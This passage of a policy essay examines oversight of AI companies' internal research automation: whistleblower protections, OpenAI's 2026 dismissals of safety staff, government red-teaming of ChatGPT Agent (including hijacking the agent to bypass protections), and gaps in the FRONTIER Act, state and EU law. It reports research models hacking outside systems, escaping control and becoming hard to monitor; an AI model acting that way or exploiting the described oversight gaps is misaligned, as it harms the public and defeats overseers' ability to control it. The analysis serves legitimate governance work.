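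The drawback in the same example is that AI research as a whole would immediately speed up, because two companies would be working at double speed that year instead of one. The calming effect would come later, if at all, because companies would keep building strong coding models for the money they also bring in. A company could also give rivals a weakened version or charge too much for access, and the rule might not bind foreign competitors. Nobody has tried the proposal, so both effects are guesses, but the speed-up seems more certain.

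Publishing the methods would be even riskier, because others could use them to speed up their own research. Evaluators need to see the methods to work out why research has accelerated, but the public can learn how fast it is going and how well the company controls it without seeing them.

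## Whistleblower channels

Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it splits computing power between capability and safety work, so outsiders still don't know the split, though some of its employees presumably do. When the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he said the company had starved his team of resources and broken public promises about its computing power, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on that year's departures. An evaluator would have needed OpenAI's internal accounts to learn this.

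A whistleblower is a current or former employee who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, or to the public. Employees come across things in their work that a company has not agreed to show evaluators, such as research models that no evaluator has heard of and written rules that staff have quietly stopped following.

Suppose an engineer notices that AI agents now approve most of her company's research code without anyone reading it, whereas a year earlier people reviewed nearly all of it. The change breaks no law and appears in no public document. An evaluator assigned to one part of one model's training would probably never learn of it, even though it directly affects whether anyone still controls the research.

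### What the engineer could report, and to whom

If a law protects only staff who assess safety risks, it leaves out the engineer who maintains the software for reviewing code, even though she is among the first to see the change. Contractors need protection too. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off for some contractors' work for almost a year, and those contractors may have had a better chance of noticing than most employees. Former staff also need protection, because many people speak only after they leave.

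What the engineer reports matters even more, because how much a whistleblower law helps depends on which kinds of report it protects. California's SB 53 provides for an anonymous internal channel, the European Union has a whistleblower directive and a reporting tool, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a proposed US law.

| Reports that a rule protects | Would the engineer's report qualify? | What she would need to show |
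|---|---|---|
| Violations of the law | No | Some other violation, since no law requires human review |
| False public statements about safety | Only if the company has said that people review the code | The statement, and records that contradict it |
| Breaches of the company's own safety policy | Only if the policy requires human review | The policy, and the log of approvals |
| Serious danger, even if it is legal | Possibly | How unreviewed code could lead to serious harm |

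Protection for reports of serious danger would be the most useful kind for research automation, because most of what outsiders want to know about is legal and wouldn't be covered by protection for reporting lawbreaking. It is also the vaguest kind. An engineer who reports that only AI agents review the company's code can't prove that this is dangerous, and the agents may even be better reviewers than tired people. A rule that covers anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger would protect her even if an investigation later found nothing wrong, but a rule that requires an actual danger would not. Under the second rule, she would have to risk her career before knowing whether she was protected.

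A rule that protects employees who report false statements by their company rewards vagueness, unless another law requires companies to describe their safeguards. If a company has told the public little about its code review, an engineer there has few statements to report as false.

She also has to choose whom to tell. An internal channel is the quickest, and it keeps secrets inside the company. Someone there may also know of an explanation, such as a second team that checks a sample of the code every week. But the managers who handle the report may be the ones who decided to stop human review. A board committee is further from that decision, though it usually depends on the same managers for information.

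A regulator with the power to demand records could check a whistleblower's account without relying on the company's goodwill. The tip would be valuable mainly because officials would know which records to request. The whistleblower could also approach an embedded evaluator, but evaluators at OpenAI would have to involve the company before speaking substantively with anyone not on its approved list.

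A whistleblower who reports anonymously can still be identified by the evidence she cites. If only five people can open an approval log, a report that cites it narrows the search to those five. A regulator could make her harder to identify by asking several companies for the same kind of log at the same time, so that the request doesn't reveal that anyone at a particular company complained.

Finally, someone has to follow up on the engineer's concern. An investigator would check how many approvals came from agents, then look for defects in a sample of the approved code. The engineer should hear the findings by a fixed date. Otherwise she can't tell whether she was wrong or the recipient ignored her, and she will start to see the press as her only option.

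### Secrecy agreements and the "right to warn"

Companies can discourage such reports by contract. In 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who no longer trusted OpenAI's leadership to handle very advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. After the news came out, OpenAI said it would not take equity from people for refusing to sign, and Altman said he had not known about the provision.

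Such a non-disparagement agreement is broader than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which would stop the engineer from publishing the approval log. The non-disparagement agreement could also stop her, after she left, from saying that the company reviews its code badly, even if she relied only on public information. It is much harder to justify, because such criticism reveals no secrets.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, and accused AI companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They argued that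 when AI companies lack effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns outside their companies.

This argument is somewhat weaker now that embedded evaluators have given the public another source of information. But those evaluators learn a lot from staff, and contracts that frighten employees will also affect what they tell evaluators.

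Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticized the signatories for giving few details of the risks they alleged. Their confidentiality agreements partly explain this, but readers still could not tell whether a signatory had seen something alarming or just disagreed with the company's strategy.

Platformer also described a pattern in the technology industry. A company sets up a safety or ethics team and supports it for a while, then cuts its funding under commercial pressure. Some of the team's members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's examples were the Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen and Google's AI ethics team after the company fired the researcher Timnit Gebru. If this pattern is typical, public whistleblowing tends to come late, when the team that should have dealt with the problem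 internally has already lost its influence.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees who worked with outside evaluators. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a summary of the newspaper's account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

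Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the same attack. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the specific violations, and it didn't itself link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In an October 9 statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the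 three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

The three had published a four-page letter the day before, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Each of them also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
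- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department didn't do.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

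They also denied telling The Information, which published an article on September 1, about concerns that OpenAI's latest Astra model was hard to monitor.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI may have found real violations and also punished them more harshly because of the work these people did. People whose job is to give internal information to outsiders have more chances to break a confidentiality rule, such as by sending a file they shouldn't have, than employees who never deal with outsiders.

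Anyone who could see the records could easily settle some of the dispute. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there is probably a record of the request. A reviewer could compare Korbak's messages to METR with what OpenAI had agreed to share. Knowing what OpenAI did when other employees committed similar violations would also help. The company may have good reasons not to publish any of this, such as its former staff's privacy or the prospect of a lawsuit. It could still give the people it dismissed written reasons for their dismissal and let someone independent check those reasons.

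A company that wants to get rid of a critic can usually cite some policy the critic has broken, so the protection whistleblower laws offer depends heavily on who has to prove the real reason. Employees who have to prove retaliation need evidence that the company holds, whereas a company that has to prove it would have dismissed anyone for the same violation must produce that evidence itself.

The case has a precedent from 2024, when *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz) discusses Aschenbrenner's account that he was dismissed after sending the board a memo about the company's security. If that account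 is right, writing to the board did not protect him. But this is only his side of the dispute, and the public has never seen all of OpenAI's evidence in either case.

### What happened to METR's access

The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and METR was among the four it announced in November, so the first fear did not come true. The second looks more justified, since the terms fell well short of employee-like access, but no public evidence links those terms to the dismissals.

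OpenAI employees approved to speak with the new evaluators know that METR's previous technical contact lost his job, and that he says his conversations with METR were the reason. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, a cautious employee might answer only the exact question an evaluator asks and volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling approved staff in writing what they may share and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Its attestation rule doesn't protect them, because it limits only what evaluators can publish.

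### How fear reduces the chance of a report

The letter said that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made current employees afraid to speak up. Nobody has measured this effect, but a hypothetical example shows why it could matter. If 20 people know about a problem and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. Real colleagues don't decide independently, though, and if they all fear the same manager, the chance that everyone stays silent is higher than this calculation implies.

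Research automation makes the problem worse by reducing the number of people who know what is happening. If agents do most of the work and only three people see how a team operates, the chance that at least one of them reports a problem is 27% if each independently has a 10% chance of speaking up, and 6% if each has a 2% chance. A company can therefore lose most of its potential whistleblowers without frightening or silencing anyone.

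It is hard to judge how well a whistleblower channel works from the number of reports alone. If a company receives no reports in a year, its staff may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel. It would be more informative to publish how many reports came in, how many the company confirmed, how long the investigations took, and how many of the people who made reports had left the company a year later. At a small company, these figures might identify someone, so a regulator could publish combined figures for the whole industry instead.

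### What a public warning can achieve

Going public can prompt a political response. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), his resignation letter on X got more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) also reports that US lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher warned that AI could escape human control.

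That is a lot of influence for one departing employee, but support for a bill is far from a law. A warning about the fate of humanity also attracts attention more easily than a report on who approves code. The engineer's discovery is much narrower and probably wouldn't spread far on social media. It is useful only if the recipient can open the company's records to check it.

Resigning ends a person's access to new information. An engineer who left in March could describe how the company reviewed code then, but by September AI agents might have taken over the remaining reviews, or the company might have brought back human reviewers. Because research automation is changing quickly, a channel that lets people report while they keep their jobs is much more useful than one that mainly serves people who have left.

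### Leaks and mistaken reports

Companies have good reasons to restrict what staff disclose. If the engineer sent a journalist the approval log, attackers might learn which kinds of code get the least scrutiny. Even a well-meant leak can help competitors. The Information's article on the Astra model, for example, covered both the worries the model raised and a secret technique behind it. The public has an interest in knowing that a model has become harder to monitor, but news of a promising technique could also encourage rivals to look for it, and if they found it, their models might become harder to monitor too.

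A company also has to be able to fire people who actually mishandle sensitive information. If raising a safety concern made someone impossible to fire, an employee who expected to be fired for another reason would have an incentive to raise one. A sensible rule would protect the report and any material the recipient needs to check it, without excusing unrelated violations.

The engineer can limit the damage by telling a regulator what records exist, where the company keeps them and which dates to look at, without copying the code or the log. The regulator can then use its own powers to request the records. This works less well if the company might delete them first, which is a reason to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also doesn't help if the engineer goes to a journalist, who can't demand the records.

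Honest reports can also be wrong. The engineer sees one part of a large system. The code she worries about may run only in a sealed test environment, or people may review it before the company uses it for anything important. A public accusation could then damage the company and her colleagues over a reasonable practice, and a correction would probably get less attention. A confidential investigation could establish this in a few days with little harm to anyone. It could also find that she was right about the facts but wrong about the danger, and outsiders would then at least learn how much of the company's code no person reads.

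## Government liaisons and legal powers of access

A government can check a whistleblower's account of a company's research only if the company has to open its records. So far, officials have mostly seen unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and the published results cover product security, not how companies do their research.

### What the government institutes see

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both test companies' models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave them and what they found.

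CAISI had spent more than a year testing OpenAI's models for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking. In July 2025 it also began looking for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the team early access so it could learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

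AISI got deeper access when, from May 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the chains of thought from the models that monitor for misuse. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. The teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

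None of this work covered OpenAI's use of models in its own research. AISI's 2026 test in which models strayed onto the internet didn't cover it either, because that test measured how well the models could hack. But an official with the kind of access AISI received, who can read the monitors' reasoning and switch off protections one at a time, could also test how a company monitors its research agents. OpenAI would have to agree to this and could end the arrangement at any time.

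### Officials, or evaluators with official backing

A government could go further and station people inside the companies, an idea that some company employees support. One such proposal, published in September 2026, has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, along with Alan Chan, who led the work on metrics described earlier. Their authorship doesn't commit their employers to the proposal.

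Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, would send government-backed outside evaluators into AI companies instead of officials. After an incident, they would investigate and report what the company should change. A few would also work at each company permanently, reading its Slack channels and logs and asking to talk to executives. Leicht wants them to watch the whole company because many of the most dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, are made long before there is a product to test.

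Leicht doesn't want to send government officials into AI companies, partly because the US government lacks people with the necessary skills. Several departments and White House offices are also fighting over who runs AI policy. If one of them built a team and then lost the fight, the team could end up with nothing to do, whereas outside evaluators could work for whoever won. The evaluators also already know the companies' safety staff. Leicht expects that people would stop posting in a Slack channel if experts from the National Security Agency joined it. Leicht also thinks a permanent government presence inside private companies is too intrusive, and compares it to the Communist Party's role in Chinese firms.

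The evaluators couldn't order a company to do anything. They would inform the government, which would have to decide what to do. If something went wrong, Leicht expects a White House official would phone the company's chief executive and ask him to let the evaluators look into it. Leicht thinks companies would comply without a law requiring them to, because OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't want to endanger their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI wouldn't want to damage their relations with the administration.

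This seems right about the companies' caution, but it is a weak basis for a permanent system. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI has delayed its listing, so pressure tied to a listing may not work on it for a while. The plan also depends on an official who wants to make the call. If the White House lost interest, the evaluators could see a serious problem and have nobody who would act on their report. Leicht's plan is mostly about informing the government, so the evaluators would also need a right to publish for the public to learn as much as it does from METR's current reports.

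Leicht finds it "objectionable" for the government to act by phone call and would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. In the meantime, the government could sign memoranda of understanding with evaluators, then contract with them, or turn some into federally funded research centers. An industry body could also set standards and choose the evaluators, though Leicht notes that many expect it to be weak.

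### Five sets of rules

The table compares how the existing and proposed rules would apply to a powerful model that a company trains and uses only for its own research.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | Must an outsider look? | Who chooses the outsider? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | They cover training and deployment, so internal use counts only if it is a form of deployment | Yes | The company | Nothing in law |
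| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Yes | Yes, if the company is large enough | The company, but the largest must pick a verifier with a government license | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and court orders |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | Nobody | No outsider has a right of access that the company could refuse |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | No | Nobody | The same as in California |
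| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the company uses the model in the EU | Usually, before a model goes on the market | The company, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its "four layers" of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

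1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

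The accord creates no legal duties, though its text mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

At first it had no dates either, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring one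 by signing a contract.

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. One could even hire a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is sound. Anthropic could satisfy the third layer with Accenture, one of its major customers, and OpenAI could do so with evaluators who must tell the company if they listen to an unapproved employee.

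### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of this into law. It was introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and its six sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements increase with the company's size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

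Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would have to publish how it decides whether to use a model internally. It would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use, normally every three months. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the audit's results.

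Very large developers would also have to retain a verifier (an "independent verification organization" in the bill) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether a company's promises are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the company keeps them. The bill explicitly includes risks from internal use in the verifier's work.

The verifier's powers would go well beyond what evaluators have obtained by agreement at OpenAI. The company would have to give the verifier unredacted records, and access to staff and systems, whenever the verifier reasonably needed them for the assessment. The company could impose confidentiality rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe every material limit on its access in its report. It would report to the company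 and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the text before officials read it.

The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. If the Attorney General thought the company had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would check the redactions against the full report. No one in a similar role checked the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic.

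A company that refused access for 100 days could be fined up to $100 million. This is 1% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent to count as very large, and some companies might be willing to pay it for secrecy. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which is probably the stronger threat.

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend use of the model, even inside the company. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and willful disobedience would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

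For research automation, the bill's main weakness is that it asks the verifier to look for catastrophic risks. The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed something like a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A company that had doubled the pace of its research could write an honest summary of these risks without mentioning the increase, unless Commerce Department regulations required the company to report it.

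The bill would also be slow to take effect. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. If the first verifier got its license in July, very large developers would have until July 2028 to retain one, four months after OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher. The quarterly summaries could start much sooner, but no government-licensed verifier would be checking them yet.

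### Support and opposition in Congress

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate licensed verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose them. They think no independent institution would have found out about the break-ins by Anthropic's models if the company had kept quiet. They also expect that insurers would start to cover AI risks if a trustworthy outside assessment were available.

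OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models. Others in the industry object to the audits and data-sharing duties in a related bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

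A drawback of the bill is that it would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law as the clause's targets. According to Leicht, a few states, including California, have already adopted licensed verifiers, and a weak or badly enforced federal version would leave them little room to do better. This worry is remote for now, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

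### State and European law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to give officials some information about internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared these laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill as they stood in January. Both state laws require companies to submit a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and say whether internal use was involved.

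Neither law provides for anyone to check the summary against the company's records. Officials receive the company's conclusions but not the test results behind them. If the engineer in the earlier example worked in California, her company could report that it manages the risks of internal use well, and officials there could not learn from the summary that only AI agents review the code.

European law is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes a research agent on its own servers in the EU. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up the development of a commercial model shouldn't count as scientific research. No court or regulator has settled the question.

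The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers risks over a model's whole life, including the time before release. But companies must submit the most detailed document, the Model Report, only when they put a model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, European officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The Commission can demand more information and fine a company that refuses, but it must first know there is something to ask about.

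### Testing the rules for gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that can let internal models escape scrutiny: unclear scope, assessments that are out of date by the time anyone reads them, and officials not knowing which models exist.

Both state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much staff rely on its results. It is also hard to tell when extensive use begins, because research models usually come into use gradually. A few researchers may try a model, and a month later half the company's experiments may depend on it. The FRONTIER Act avoids the word by requiring a decision about any internal use. The accord's terms are too general for anyone to tell how far they apply.

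The timing of disclosure is harder to fix. Companies can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools at any time, because no customers depend on a stable version. Under the state laws, the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Small changes over a month could add up to a much more capable system without the company having to report any of them.

A company can start using even a major new model between two reports. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. If a company started using such a model a week after filing its summary and announced it six weeks later, officials would read about it in the news long before the next summary. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a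 company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would instead monitor the company continuously and have seven days to report if an earlier favorable judgment no longer held. This could work well, provided the verifiers see changes as they happen.

The third gap is that officials need information to know which records to demand, but often can't get that information without demanding records. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill in their comparison. It would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and even a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request, which on paper is among the strongest powers of access in any of these proposals. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the company,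 and a company could run a powerful research model internally for years without giving officials a reason to ask for it.

New York partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to register, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Under the Act, however, companies would register their names, addresses, owners and contacts but not their models, so officials would not know which models to ask about. Companies could also be required to provide a confidential list of every model above a certain size that they use internally, updated whenever a new one goes into service. This would be a small addition and would help officials more than another general summary. The list would have included the OpenAI research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

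### Too few experts and no agreed measure

Stationing a permanent team as large as METR's at Anthropic with each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 evaluators. That isn't a large number, but few people have the skills, and AI companies want to hire them too. Leicht considers METR the only organization close to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research making progress toward that, and warns against making the government depend on one evaluator.

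More funding would help attract experts. An earlier draft law from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay critical experts more than the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act would require a government watchdog to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers. Leicht adds that official recognition would also attract researchers, because they would see that they can have at least as much influence outside an AI company as on its safety team.

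It is also unclear what the experts would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to a proposed federal framework because there are no agreed tests for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. CAISI would have had to develop the tests later, with the companies it would be measuring. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, it is still not settled which attacks companies must report.

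This is a good argument against a law that bans research above some level of automation, but a much weaker one against giving officials access. Officials don't need a definition of recursive self-improvement to ask how much computing power a company's own agents use, or which actions those agents may take without approval. The answers would make it easier to agree on a measure later.

### Capture

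Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year may come to see things its way. Leicht acknowledges this risk but thinks it is greater today, when evaluators need the company's invitation. Once the government requires their presence, they can displease the company without losing access. Governments can also rotate evaluators and support several evaluation organizations at once. The government would still need to build some expertise of its own to oversee the evaluators.

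The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. Its verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their license if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But the company would still choose its verifier and could look for the most agreeable one. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check the verifier's findings. Letting the government assign verifiers would be simpler, though companies would then worry about getting an incompetent or hostile one.

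The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Without this protection, few organizations would take the job, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But it also gives verifiers less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their license has to be their main incentive.

### Leaks

Officials with access to every leading company know more secrets than any one competitor could steal. They would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and an official might later take a job at a rival.

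The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would restrict risk and incident reports to officials who need them, and would exempt the verifiers' reports from public records requests. During the annual audit, a company could require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes. These measures should prevent most careless leaks. The think tank IFP also wants US agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and to test those guidelines in a government facility. If the government can't protect the most sensitive records as well as the companies do, its officials should read them on company premises.

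Technology may eventually reduce how much of a company's work outsiders have to see. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include speeding up work on tools that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement about AI. With such tools, a company might be able to prove that it stayed within a limit on computing power without revealing what it computed.

### Political misuse and state power

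An administration could plausibly use its access to punish a company it dislikes. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, and a power to suspend his company's models would be tempting to use against him.

The FRONTIER Act includes quite a few protections against this. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would get a copy of every order. But the Secretary would only have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, and so could overrule the government's own expert.

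The phone calls Leicht describes have none of these protections. A company that received one would get no written reasons and have no order to challenge, and the public might never learn of the call. The bill would forbid federal officials from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through such an order, which should prevent at least some of these calls.

The government could also abuse what it learns, or the models themselves. Officials who discover that a company has an automated researcher may want it for their own purposes. Leicht fears that national security agencies would take over and that power would move even further from democratic control. The main reason for using outside evaluators is to keep some distance between the state and the companies. This is sensible, but evaluators who report only to the government can't warn the public about the government.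 The FRONTIER Act doesn't solve this problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activities, so a verifier would have no duty to assess what federal agencies lawfully do with a company's most powerful model.

People who worry about concentrated power therefore have reason to want some of the findings to go to other readers, such as courts, state officials and both parties in Congress. The bill lets state attorneys general request the verifiers' reports. Leaving things as they are wouldn't avoid the problem, because unelected companies already hold that power.

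### A subpoena from Congress

Congressional committees can already demand records without a new law. They can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, and Leicht expects that the next Congress may do so. At present lawmakers mostly write letters, and Leicht complains that employees soon disavow the answers their companies give. Executives and employees would have to be more careful under oath.

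A subpoena works best when someone already knows which documents to ask for. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee could ask for those warnings by date and author. A demand for "all records on research automation" would be much less useful, because the company might deliver millions of pages of agent transcripts, more than any congressional staff could read.

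Congressional committees can be slow to enforce their demands for records. A company can negotiate for months about which records to hand over. If it refuses, the committee has to go through contempt proceedings, which usually depend on the Justice Department or the courts. By the time the committee gets the records, they might describe a model the company replaced long ago. The majority party also decides whom to investigate, and committees sometimes leak confidential information.

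A committee could also subpoena an evaluator. METR's researchers have seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse anyone from complying with a congressional subpoena. This would be a quick way to get a second reader for the study. But it would make companies warier of letting evaluators in, and they could refuse as long as access is voluntary.

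## What inspectors and auditors achieved in other industries

Other industries have had similar arrangements for decades, including officials who work inside companies and auditors whom the audited company pays. Some failed so badly that official inquiries investigated why. In one case, economists ran a randomized experiment on how to make auditors honest.

### Resident inspectors and the hole at Davis-Besse

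The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the country. These resident inspectors are government employees who work at the plant full time, watch how staff run and repair it, and read the owner's records of problems. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Evaluators want much the same access at AI companies, but they need the company's consent to get it.

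Nuclear plant owners pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) costs, but they can't choose their inspectors or stop paying because of a bad report. The NRC also moves inspectors to another plant after several years so that they don't get too close to the staff.

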